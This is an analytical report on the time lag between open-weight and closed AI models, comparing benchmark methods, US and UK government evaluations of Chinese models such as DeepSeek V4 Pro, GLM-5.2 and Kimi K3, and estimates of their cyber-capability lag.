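A reader of the study noticed an odd consequence of this choice. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 has a lag of about ten months at one threshold, although the model as a whole was not ten months behind. An author replied that a closed model had passed that threshold about ten months earlier, and that Kimi K2.5 was the first open-weight model to do so. The lag measures how long open-weight models as a group took to reach the threshold after a closed model did, and the study assigns it to the first one that reached it.

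The same discussion considers a hypothetical case for DeepSeek V4 Pro, released on 24 April 2026. If the organisation behind the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2 had scored the model at 40% or more, the model would have crossed many thresholds at once. It would have trailed Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 by five months at the higher thresholds. At the lower ones, it would have trailed xAI's Grok 4 or GPT-5 Pro by eight or nine months, on the reader's count. The author thought this would be about right and said he would lean towards accepting at least the highest crossings. CAISI did measure 46% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but the study excludes that result because CAISI's test conditions differ from those behind the other scores.

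In this example, an estimate made at release would put DeepSeek V4 Pro at most five months behind, while the threshold method would also include the longer lags. This could explain part of the difference between the private figure of 8 to 10 months and the shorter estimates from combined indices. It cannot explain the difference between private and public benchmarks, because the paper applied the same rule to both.

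### WeirdML and the low point of January 2025

*Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an earlier post by WeirdML's developers, covered that benchmark alone in 2025. WeirdML consists of 19 unusual machine-learning problems, which models try to solve by writing code. A model has five attempts per run, and the accuracy of its best attempt counts as the result. The developers usually ran each model five times on every problem and averaged the results. They also retested older models so that the whole series uses the same tasks.

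On WeirdML, open-weight models took 13 months to match GPT-4, again with Llama 3.1-405B. The benchmark's developers counted from the GPT-4 version of 13 June 2023 because the original March 2023 version could not take in enough text for the tasks. Counting from March would make the lag 16 months.

DeepSeek-R1 was the first really capable open-weight reasoning model, but neither it nor the improved version of May 2025, DeepSeek-R1-0528, caught up with OpenAI's reasoning models on WeirdML. By the summer, Alibaba's Qwen3, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 had roughly matched DeepSeek but not surpassed it. Eleven months after the release of o1-preview, no open-weight model had matched the advance it brought. WeirdML's developers concluded that the gap was not shrinking, but called this tentative because they had so little data.

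The WeirdML result also affects how to read the trend in the larger study. DeepSeek-R1 matched o1-preview on some benchmarks in January 2025, which added several lags of 4.3 months at that date. Where it fell short, the lag continued until a later model caught up, so it is longer and appears later in the chart. The low point in January 2025 and the rise afterwards therefore partly reflect the uneven success of a single model. The 110 lags are also not 110 independent observations, since one release can add a similar lag on several benchmarks at once.

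### Three periods, three sets of tests

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI and computer chips, reached a very different conclusion about the trend. They argue that each benchmark suits the models of its time, so using a single set of tests for all years is a mistake. They divided the history of language models into three eras, with different tests for each. For most scores they ran the models themselves, using the software and settings available when each open-weight model came out, and took the rest from Artificial Analysis and a public coding leaderboard.

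Within each era, the best result on a test counts as 100, and a model's overall score is the unweighted average of its results. The lag is the time open-weight models took to pass the closed model that opened the era.

| Era | Tests include | Closed model | Open-weight model that passed it | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GSM8K, HumanEval, TriviaQA, MMLU-Pro | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1-405B, July 2024 | about 17 |
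| Reasoning | AIME, Humanity's Last Exam | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1-0528, May 2025 | 8.5 |
| Agentic | Terminal-Bench 2.1, BrowseComp-Plus, τ³-banking, DeepSWE | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 4.8 |
| Agentic | the same four | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 |

The 17 months start in March 2023, when OpenAI made GPT-3.5 Turbo available to programmers. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time to catch up has halved with each era.

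The three eras provide only two halvings, and both depend on the choice of models. SemiAnalysis starts the last era with Claude Opus 4.5 because most experts regard it as the first reliable agent, meaning a model that can carry out long tasks with software tools. GPT-5.2 came out 17 days later and scored higher on SemiAnalysis' own tests. If the era started with GPT-5.2 instead, the time to catch up would be six months, about 30% shorter than in the reasoning era rather than 50% shorter.

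The first interval may be too long. Llama 3.1-405B scored 86, well above GPT-3.5 Turbo's 75.7. Llama 3-70B came out three months earlier, and its instruction-trained version beat GPT-3.5 Turbo by 12 points on MMLU. If it also passed GPT-3.5 Turbo on SemiAnalysis' four tests, the lag was less than 14 months.

The middle interval varies widely with the choice of tests, even when the starting model is the same. Open-weight models took 4.3 months to match o1-preview on several benchmarks in the LessWrong study, 8.5 months on SemiAnalysis' tests and more than eleven months on WeirdML. DeepSeek-R1 was 12.1 points behind on SemiAnalysis' scale when it was released. SemiAnalysis describes Meta's Llama 4 Maverick as ending the momentum that DeepSeek had created, though many people had expected Llama 4 to narrow the gap in 2025.

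In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, the company Doubleword calculated backward-looking lags on 18 benchmarks from Artificial Analysis and found that the average has stayed almost constant at just under five months. The lag on coding has fallen from 15 months to one or two, while the lag on most other benchmarks has grown moderately.

The date in Doubleword's title shows the risk of extrapolating from one favourable measure. Doubleword notes that one way of measuring the lag would imply parity by Christmas, while another gives a steady lag of five months that may be growing. By Raschka's count, the lag on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index was 93 days on 3 December 2026.

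The difference between coding and other fields could explain much of the disagreement over the trend. SemiAnalysis' latest tests are mostly programming and other work with software tools, where open-weight developers have gained most. The LessWrong study also includes mathematics, visual puzzles and long texts. In Interconnects, Nathan Lambert, who advocates open models, puts the overall gap at about six months and says it is holding steady. Many people expected it to grow, and he is surprised that it hasn't, because the leading American companies have far more computing power, purchased data and user data.

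### Longer tasks and furniture

METR's time horizon measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, which makes it closer to ordinary work than most benchmarks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR fits a curve for each model to predict its chance of success from the time a human expert needs for the task. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve reaches those probabilities. The tasks come mostly from software engineering and machine-learning research.

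Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released on 6 November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 58 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. A reader of *How far behind are open models?* gave these figures and noted that they are on a par with those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 24 February 2025. The lag is therefore 8.4 months. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon had been clearly shorter, the first closed model to match Kimi K2 Thinking would have been OpenAI's o3, released on 16 April 2025, and the lag would have been 6.7 months.

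Moonshot AI's own results made Kimi K2 Thinking look much closer to the frontier. It scored 44.9% on Humanity's Last Exam and 60.2% on BrowseComp, a test of web research, and VentureBeat reported that it had beaten GPT-5, then three months old, on both. Kimi K2 Thinking was thus at most three months behind on those two tests, compared with seven or eight months on METR's tasks. METR uses outside companies to run Chinese models so that its tasks stay private, and according to the LessWrong post, faults at such companies can lower a model's score. Even so, a fault would have to be severe to account for the whole difference.

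The forum user louismegatron argues from METR's older data that the difference matters little in practice, because a Chinese open-weight model can match the closed leader by trying each task twice and still cost less. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt and the attempts are independent, it succeeds at least once in n attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 75% for two attempts at p = 50%. Independence is doubtful, because a model that lacks a needed skill will fail every time. Somebody also has to recognise which attempt succeeded, which can take as long as the work itself when there is no automatic scoring.

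METR has not provided a newer comparison. Its current task set, introduced in January 2026, had no results for Chinese models when louismegatron wrote. METR also considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks. This makes it hard to measure the lag behind the newest closed models, because a horizon in that range gives no definite threshold for open-weight models to reach.

In Epoch AI's furniture-assembly test, models answer questions about 60 photographs of three pieces of IKEA furniture under construction. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months, with open-weight models about seven months behind. If the score rose steadily and all the photographs count equally, that gain is about three photographs a month, so three more correct answers could shorten the lag by a month. The seven-month figure is therefore approximate,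 but it is still longer than the four to six months on public benchmarks. Developers have probably done less targeted training for this kind of task than for coding or mathematics.

### Is the lag longer on real work?

The LessWrong authors suspect that open-weight models are even further behind on real work than on private benchmarks. They argue that all developers tend to train on the kinds of task in benchmarks, because tasks a computer can check are convenient for both training and benchmarking. Large closed developers probably have more varied data and more business customers to learn from, and depend less on benchmark scores for their reputation. The authors call this speculation and say it is not based mainly on their data.

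Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, scored higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis' agentic tests, but Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better products, such as the programming tool Claude Code, and largely to the limits of benchmarks as a measure of real work. Developers can easily raise their scores on public tests by training models on exercises that closely resemble them.

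A wider set of benchmarks, though, favours Fable 5. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counts Kimi K3's wins on the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot AI published results. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, but Fable 5 on only 12. The SemiAnalysis staff's preference therefore agrees with most of the benchmarks that Moonshot AI itself chose. Its disagreement with SemiAnalysis' average may come from the small number of tests in that average rather than from a general difference between benchmarks and work.

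Two models have lag estimates from both a general index and work-like tests. Kimi K2.6 was 5.0 months behind on Epoch AI's general index and took 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5 on SemiAnalysis' tests of software engineering, research and office work. These figures do not fit the claim that work-like tasks always produce longer lags. GLM-5.2 fits it better, with a lag of 3.4 months on the Artificial Analysis index and six months on SemiAnalysis' tests. For Kimi K2 Thinking, METR's tasks gave a much longer lag than the developer's published results, and AISI found a similar contrast in 2025.

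The longest lags come from tests that developers could not easily prepare for, whether or not the tests resemble work. WeirdML's problems are deliberately strange and unlike most people's work, and open-weight models took longer to match o1-preview there than on any other test described above. SemiAnalysis' tests resemble paid work much more closely and give shorter lags. Much real work also involves unfamiliar files, customers and instructions, so the lag there is plausibly longer than on public benchmarks. None of these studies measured that lag directly. To do so, researchers would have to give people closed and open-weight models with known release dates for the same jobs and compare the results.

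Usage figures are weaker evidence of the lag. By August 2026, Fireworks, a company that runs open-weight models for customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day, according to Cloutier and colleagues. That was twice the volume OpenAI's API had handled at the end of March. Many customers evidently find open-weight models good enough for some work, but low prices would attract them even if the lag were long.

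How much the lag matters also depends on how closely people supervise the work. In the discussion of *How far behind are open models?*, a programmer with access to Claude Opus 4.6 and a small Qwen model wrote that he sometimes chose Qwen because its limits forced him to understand the code. He thought an open-weight model at the level of Claude Sonnet 4.5 would serve an experienced developer well, but frontier models were clearly better when nobody intended to check the result.

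## The lag in US government evaluations

DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models when it came out in April 2026, according to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026). On the Artificial Analysis index, the same model was 2.2 months behind.

CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the US Department of Commerce, is the AI industry's main point of contact in the federal government. President Trump's AI Action Plan also directs it to evaluate leading Chinese models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

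CAISI therefore compares American models with Chinese ones, rather than closed models with open-weight ones. The two comparisons are nearly the same, since the best American models are closed and the Chinese models in these evaluations have open weights. But CAISI described V4 Pro only as the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. If another open-weight model was better at the time, open-weight models as a group trailed by less than eight months.

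### How CAISI runs the tests

CAISI tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five domains: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It says it committed to the benchmarks beforehand rather than choosing them by their results. Two of the nine, CAISI's own PortBench and the semi-private part of the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2, are not public. "Semi-private" means a few outside organisations may have seen the tasks.

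To test Chinese models, CAISI downloads the weights from Hugging Face and runs them on its own cloud servers with the settings the developer recommends. Faults at outside hosting companies, which may have affected METR's results for Chinese models, therefore cannot lower CAISI's scores. For GLM-5.2, CAISI used a compressed version that stores numbers in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai seems to offer that version to its own customers. CAISI checked its set-up for V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 by reproducing the developers' results on GPQA Diamond.

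CAISI accesses the American models through cloud services. For its GLM-5.2 assessment, it tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview with their system-level safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not hide their capabilities. The public versions keep these safeguards on, so ordinary users may get less from the closed models than CAISI's scores suggest.

For tasks that require software tools, CAISI runs every model with the same simple agent program and the same token budget. The budget is 500,000 weighted tokens per task on SWE-Bench Verified and one million on PortBench. An output token counts in full, a token of new input counts for 23%, and every token of total input counts for another 2%. Total input has its own small weight because an agent sends its whole history back to the model at each step. An agent that writes 200,000 tokens, reads 500,000 new tokens, and sends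 20 million input tokens in total uses 200,000 + 115,000 + 400,000 = 715,000 weighted tokens.

Equal budgets prevent a tester from giving one model more time than another. They do not equalise spending, so the results do not reflect the extra attempts a customer could afford with a model whose tokens are cheap. A model that needs long reasoning may also run out of budget on a task it could have finished.

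### From answers to a rating

Like Epoch AI, CAISI uses a method based on item response theory, but it fits the formula to individual tasks instead of whole benchmarks. Its version has one parameter for each task:

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the probability that a model solves a task, θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. Unlike the ECI formula, this one gives every task the same slope. CAISI says it chose this variant because it is simple and predicts well.

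The odds of solving a task are p / (1 − p), which in this formula equals e^(θ − δ). If two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their abilities. CAISI reports abilities on a scale like chess Elo ratings, where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds. One unit of θ is therefore about 174 points.

CAISI's ratings in the V4 Pro evaluation, with 95% confidence intervals, were:

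| Model | Rating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1260 ± 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 999 ± 27 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 ± 28 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 ± 46 |

GPT-5.5 is rated 460 points above V4 Pro, so its odds of solving any given task are about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)). If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. GPT-5.5 should succeed about 61% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves 10% of the time, and about 99% of the time on one that V4 Pro solves 90% of the time. If the errors in the two ratings are independent, the difference is between 420 and 500 points, and the 93% becomes a range of 92% to 95%.

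Average scores on a benchmark differ by less than this. On ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5.5 scored 79% and V4 Pro scored 46%, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task were only about 4.4 times V4 Pro's. Both models solve most of a benchmark's easiest tasks and fail most of its hardest, so the large difference appears only on the tasks in between. Part of the discrepancy may also arise because a single ability number does not describe the models perfectly.

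Under this formula, a model's rating depends on the weighted number of tasks it solves, not on which tasks they are. If two models take the same tasks, and one does better in mathematics while the other does better by the same amount in cyber, they get the same rating. The rating therefore depends heavily on the weights. CAISI weights the five domains equally, and the benchmarks within each domain equally.

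The evaluation of V4 Pro used one test each in cyber and abstract reasoning, two each in software engineering and natural sciences, and three in mathematics. If the weights apply to these nine tests alone, the cyber test and ARC-AGI-2 count for 20% each, PortBench for 10%, and each mathematics test for about 7%. The actual shares may differ because the fit, which covers 16 benchmarks and 35 models, also includes older benchmarks.

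### The evaluations from 2025 to 2026

| Chinese model | Date of CAISI's publication | CAISI's finding | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | September 2025 | behind the best American model on almost every test | none given |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | below GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 on agentic tasks | none given |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | similar to GPT-5 | about 8 |
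| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | similar to GPT-5.2 | about 6, from the release dates |

In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some of which measured security and censorship. According to NIST, the DeepSeek models trailed most in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than DeepSeek V3.1.

Two months later, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking and found it only modestly better than V3.1. Moonshot AI had reported that the model beat GPT-5 on two tests. In CAISI's evaluation, it beat GPT-5 on only one of eight tests, a set of competition mathematics problems, where it scored 93.1% to GPT-5's 91.8%. On SWE-Bench Verified, it scored 56.2% to GPT-5's 63.0%. GPT-5 was three months old when Kimi K2 Thinking came out, so the lag was more than three months on most of these tests.

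Kimi K2 Thinking scored 5 to 18 points higher than the older Claude Opus 4 on GPQA and both mathematics tests, but about 10 points lower on SWE-Bench Verified. It also scored lower on both cyber tests.

V4 Pro reached GPT-5's general level in CAISI's tests. It came out eight and a half months after GPT-5, which agrees with CAISI's figure of about eight. CAISI also says the American frontier tends to lead the Chinese one by roughly eight months across its whole chart, which has a straight trend line through each country's record-setting models. The horizontal distance between the lines is the lag, which is the same at every level if the lines are parallel and grows over time if the American line is steeper.

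Statistical error in V4 Pro's rating cannot explain why CAISI's lag is so much longer than the one from the Artificial Analysis index. If GPT-5's rating is about 800, as the match with V4 Pro implies, the best American rating rose by about 460 points in the eight and a half months from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, or 54 points a month. At that pace, an error of 28 points corresponds to about half a month. The rise was slower at first, and Claude Opus 4.6, released six months after GPT-5, was only about 200 points higher. Even at that slower pace, the error corresponds to less than a month.

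### Did the lag fall from eight months to six?

GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June 2026, just over six months after GPT-5.2, the model CAISI found most similar to it in overall capabilities. V4 Pro's lag was eight and a half months at release and would have grown to more than ten by 16 June. GLM-5.2 therefore seems to have cut Chinese developers' lag by about four months.

GLM-5.2's scores show a smaller advance. It scored within about two points of V4 Pro on seven of the eight benchmarks given to both models, and seven points higher on the eighth, a cybersecurity test.

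CAISI changed its tests between the V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 assessments. The GLM-5.2 assessment omits the abstract reasoning domain and adds a cyber benchmark for which V4 Pro has no score. The omitted domain consisted of ARC-AGI-2, one of V4 Pro's weakest tests. V4 Pro averaged 7.7 percentage points below Claude Opus 4.6 across all five domains, but only 5.3 points below when abstract reasoning is excluded. These averages are a rough substitute for CAISI's ratings, but they suggest that part of the apparent improvement comes from the change in tests.

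CAISI charted GLM-5.2's overall rating but did not publish the number, so readers cannot calculate how large that part is. Six months is the better estimate of GLM-5.2's lag on the tests CAISI used in July, but it does not establish that the general lag had shortened since V4 Pro.

GLM-5.2 remains the latest model in CAISI's general comparisons. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only cyber capabilities. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.3 from 17 September, which is also limited to cyber. CAISI has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

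### Developers' results and CAISI's

DeepSeek's own test results imply a much shorter lag for V4 Pro. According to CAISI's summary of DeepSeek's technical report, V4 Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

The two sets of results are easier to reconcile when each domain is considered separately. On CAISI's five science and mathematics tests, V4 Pro scored higher than Opus 4.6 on four and one point lower on the fifth, which supports DeepSeek's claim in these fields. V4 Pro was 5 points behind Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Verified and 14 to 17 points behind on PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and the cyber test. DeepSeek's report did not include the last three, which make up half of CAISI's suite under the weights above.

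DeepSeek may have trained V4 Pro for the kinds of task in its report, so that the model's skills carried over poorly to unfamiliar tests. It may also have left out benchmarks on which the model did badly. Contamination is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the cyber test is public and V4 Pro did poorly on it too. CAISI's results cannot distinguish between these explanations, but under any of them DeepSeek's figures make the model look closer to the frontier than it is on a broader set of tasks.

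One of CAISI's charts overstates the contrast between the benchmarks DeepSeek chose and CAISI's tests, because it includes only the CAISI tests on which V4 Pro trailed. The eight-month estimate does not have this problem, since it uses the whole suite.

Z.ai similarly claimed that GLM-5.2's coding capability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding. But GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on PortBench, significantly below even Opus 4.6, which had scored 60% in the V4 Pro evaluation. CAISI created PortBench and keeps it private, so Z.ai could not have prepared its model for those particular tasks.

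### Is CAISI neutral?

The US government funds these evaluations and also wants American companies to beat their foreign rivals. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. NIST describes CAISI as a key part of its efforts to secure American leadership in AI. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, an article on the V4 Pro evaluation, says CAISI "likely has its own political agenda".

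The Decoder cites as evidence CAISI's chart, which shows a widening gap, and the Artificial Analysis index, which shows a roughly constant one. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because in its text CAISI describes a typical lead of eight months and does not say that the lead is growing. The two organisations also use different tests and scales, and a gap can grow in points without growing in months.

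Political interest can favour either a long or a short lag, because a long one supports the claim that American AI dominates and a short one supports the claim that Chinese AI is a threat. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cited NIST's finding that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet in arguing that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in critical areas. CAISI has also published results that favour Chinese developers, including V4 Pro's lower cost and GLM-5.2's relatively good resistance to agent-hijacking attacks.

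CAISI says it fixed the suite in advance, which would rule out picking tests after seeing the results. The V4 Pro evaluation includes no dated record of that commitment, so readers have to rely on CAISI's account. The commitment also doesn't explain why CAISI chose these domains and weighted them equally. CAISI already knew from its 2025 evaluation that DeepSeek's models were weakest in software engineering and cyber, and those domains later made up two-fifths of the rating. There are good security reasons to test both, and both were in the earlier evaluation, but a suite with more mathematics and science would have given V4 Pro a shorter lag.

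The private tests are harder for outsiders to check. In May 2026, CAISI promised a detailed description of PortBench, but in July it published only a short one. But Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which builds tests with CAISI, told FedScoop that governments need tests the models have never seen, because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones. Scale AI has a commercial interest in this view, though the difference between public and private benchmarks in the LessWrong study supports it.

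That study is also the best outside check on CAISI's general estimate. It found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks, close to CAISI's figure, without using CAISI's ARC-AGI-2 score for V4 Pro. On its narrow cyber tasks, AISI independently found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6, the same match that CAISI reported. Neither comparison confirms the exact lag, but both make it unlikely that CAISI's result is due only to American bias.

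CAISI's cost comparison is narrower than its capability rating. CAISI looked for American models that neither performed significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks nor cost significantly more per token, and only GPT-5.4 mini qualified. V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, and the differences ranged from 53% less to 41% more. These figures cover only tasks that both models solved, so they leave out money spent on failed attempts. In September 2025, by contrast, NIST reported that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek V3.1 for similar performance.

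The relative cost depends heavily on the type of work. At the developers' own prices, which CAISI used, V4 Pro cost more than twice as much as GPT-5.4 mini for new input, but about a fifth as much for input it had already processed and 23% less for output. V4 Pro is therefore relatively cheaper for long agent runs, which send the same text many times. Other companies can host an open-weight model and charge less or more than its developer. The eight-month estimate does not take cost into account.

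CAISI's evaluations report only average scores for each benchmark, not results on individual tasks. CAISI could publish the numbers of the tasks each model solved and still keep the contents of the PortBench tasks secret. Other researchers could then refit the ratings with different weights, or leave out abstract reasoning for V4 Pro as well as GLM-5.2, and see how much of the eight-month lag remained.

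## The lag in cyber capability

CAISI's general rating of DeepSeek V4 Pro gave cyber the same weight as each of four other domains, so a model's general lag is a poor guide to its lag in cyber. Security agencies want a separate figure because attackers and defenders of computer systems use the same skills. AISI has tested the cyber capabilities of leading models since 2023, and the jumps it saw in closed models in April 2026 prompted international warnings to prepare.

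Cyber also has more test data than any other hazardous field, largely because its tests are easy to score and safe to run. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a common type of cyber test, the model has to find a hidden string of text, and a program can check the answer. Testers can also simulate a company's network and attack it as often as they like without harming anyone. Developers publish cyber results in the safety documents that accompany new models. By June 2026, there was enough data to build the index of about fifteen cyber benchmarks described in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

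### Short tasks and a simulated network

In July 2026, AISI published its first estimate of how far open-weight models lag in cyber capability. It tested models on both short tasks and long simulated attacks.

The short tasks each test a specific skill, such as cryptography or finding flaws in websites. AISI has 96 of them and used 70, so that it could compare the new models with older ones. It sorts the tasks by the experience a person would need:

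| Level | Experience needed | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | technical background, little cybersecurity | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four levels, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed similarly to Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it. The closest matches stayed the same when AISI used all 96 tasks and allowed 50 million tokens per task. The match is least certain at the expert level, where a single task accounts for an eighth of the score.

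For the long test, AISI's experts built simulated networks in which an attack takes many steps in a fixed order. The main network, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and about 20 computers, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, and AISI compared the average number of steps completed.

GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and did not lead the closed models in cyber even at release, so V4 Pro lagged by at least seven months on this test. AISI's summary estimate of four to seven months for both open-weight models does not reflect this result.

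AISI treats the network comparison as weaker evidence because it has few networks but many short tasks. AISI also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the cyber skill for the next step or because it cannot keep a long plan going. The networks are easier targets than well-defended real ones, since they have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

AISI's earlier internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 found lags of 6 to 10 months. AISI concludes that the gap has narrowed. The evidence is limited because the new figure comes from only two open-weight models and AISI did not publish the earlier results in detail. AISI also observed rapid progress among closed models up to February 2026, so open-weight models may have shortened their lag in months without coming closer in skill.

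CAISI matched GLM-5.2 to the same closed model with different tests. It fitted a cyber rating, separate from its general one, to two current benchmarks and two older ones. On this rating GLM-5.2 was similar to Opus 4.6, so its lag was again about four months. These are the scores of GLM-5.2 and three newer closed models on the current benchmarks:

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive Diamond |
|---|---|---|
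| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

ExploitBench tests how far a model can get in exploiting 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. CTF-Archive is a collection of difficult capture-the-flag exercises. GPT-5.5, released about eight weeks before GLM-5.2, scored nearly twice as high on both. A four-month lag can therefore coincide with a large score gap if closed models have just improved sharply.

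### Why Kimi K3 has no lag in months

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, with the weights to follow by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested it and published the results on 23 July, with an update in August. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 in "The Last Ones". GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, while the most capable American models reached 28.5.

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs. Four publicly released closed models had already done so, the best of them in six or seven of ten runs. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, but Kimi K3 did not reach the highest severity level on any of the 41 tasks. The leading models reached it on an average of 20 tasks.

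Ten runs give only a rough idea of how often a model succeeds. One success in ten is consistent with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%. The ExploitBench result is clearer. If its 41 tasks are a fair sample, a model that fails all of them probably has a true success rate below about 7%, compared with 49% for the leaders.

These results show a gap in scores but not a lag in time, because the institutes did not identify a closed model that performed at about the same level as Kimi K3. They compared it in detail with the leading closed models, which were much better, and with GLM-5.2, which was worse. They also rated Kimi K3 on CAISI's cyber scale, but they used only ExploitBench because the way the model was hosted limited the tests they could run. Its rating is therefore less certain than those of the other models.

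The results suggest a rough upper limit on the lag. On CAISI's scale, Kimi K3 scores higher than GLM-5.2, which scores about the same as Opus 4.6. The first closed model to match Kimi K3 was therefore probably newer than Opus 4.6, so the lag was probably less than about five and a half months. On the simulated network, GLM-5.2 matched only Opus 4.5, so the same reasoning gives a limit of nearly eight months.

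Small differences in testing also affect scores. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's July report and 24% in the joint assessment two weeks later. Kimi K3's eight-point lead is about three times that difference, so the test set-up is unlikely to explain it.

### Measuring cyber tasks by their length

Lyptus Research, a non-profit AI safety group in Australia, estimated the lag from the length of the tasks that models can complete. It applied METR's time-horizon method to offensive cybersecurity.

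The study grew out of an earlier attempt by Sean Peters, whose move into AI safety research led to the founding of Lyptus. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) reports that in June 2025 he found a horizon of six minutes for the best models, doubling about every five months. He noted clear weaknesses in that work, including that each model had only one attempt at a task. Lyptus recruited ten professional security practitioners for the later study, according to Peters's *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*.

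The new study evaluated models from GPT-2 in 2019 to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex in 2026 on 291 tasks. The tasks came from seven benchmarks, ranging from simple command-line exercises to CyberGym, which uses flaws in real software, according to 4o4-ai's *Import AI 452*, which relays a summary by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The best models had a 50% horizon of about three hours. Z.ai's GLM-5, the predecessor of GLM-5.2, trailed the best closed models by 5.7 months.

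The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the horizon has also doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. If the horizon doubles every d months and a model lags the closed frontier by L months, the frontier's horizon is 2^(L/d) times as long as the model's. Here L and d are equal, so GLM-5 could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed models of the same date.

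AISI's own estimate of the doubling time in cyber before Mythos Preview stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model AISI leaves out. At that rate, closed models can complete tasks 1.7 to 2 times as long as trailing models can if the lag is four months, and 2.6 to 3.3 times as long if it is seven.

The absolute horizons are much less reliable than these ratios. Between Peters' two studies, the best horizon rose from six minutes to about three hours, or roughly five doublings. Less than a year separates the models involved, so at either of his doubling times the horizon should have doubled only about twice. The changes in method must account for much of the increase. They affect estimates of the lag less, because each study used the same tests for open-weight and closed models.

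The token budget has an equally large effect. GPT-5.3-Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million, according to The Decoder. That increase is 1.8 doublings, or about ten months of progress at the study's rate. Giving closed models a larger budget than open-weight ones could therefore produce a difference bigger than the lag.

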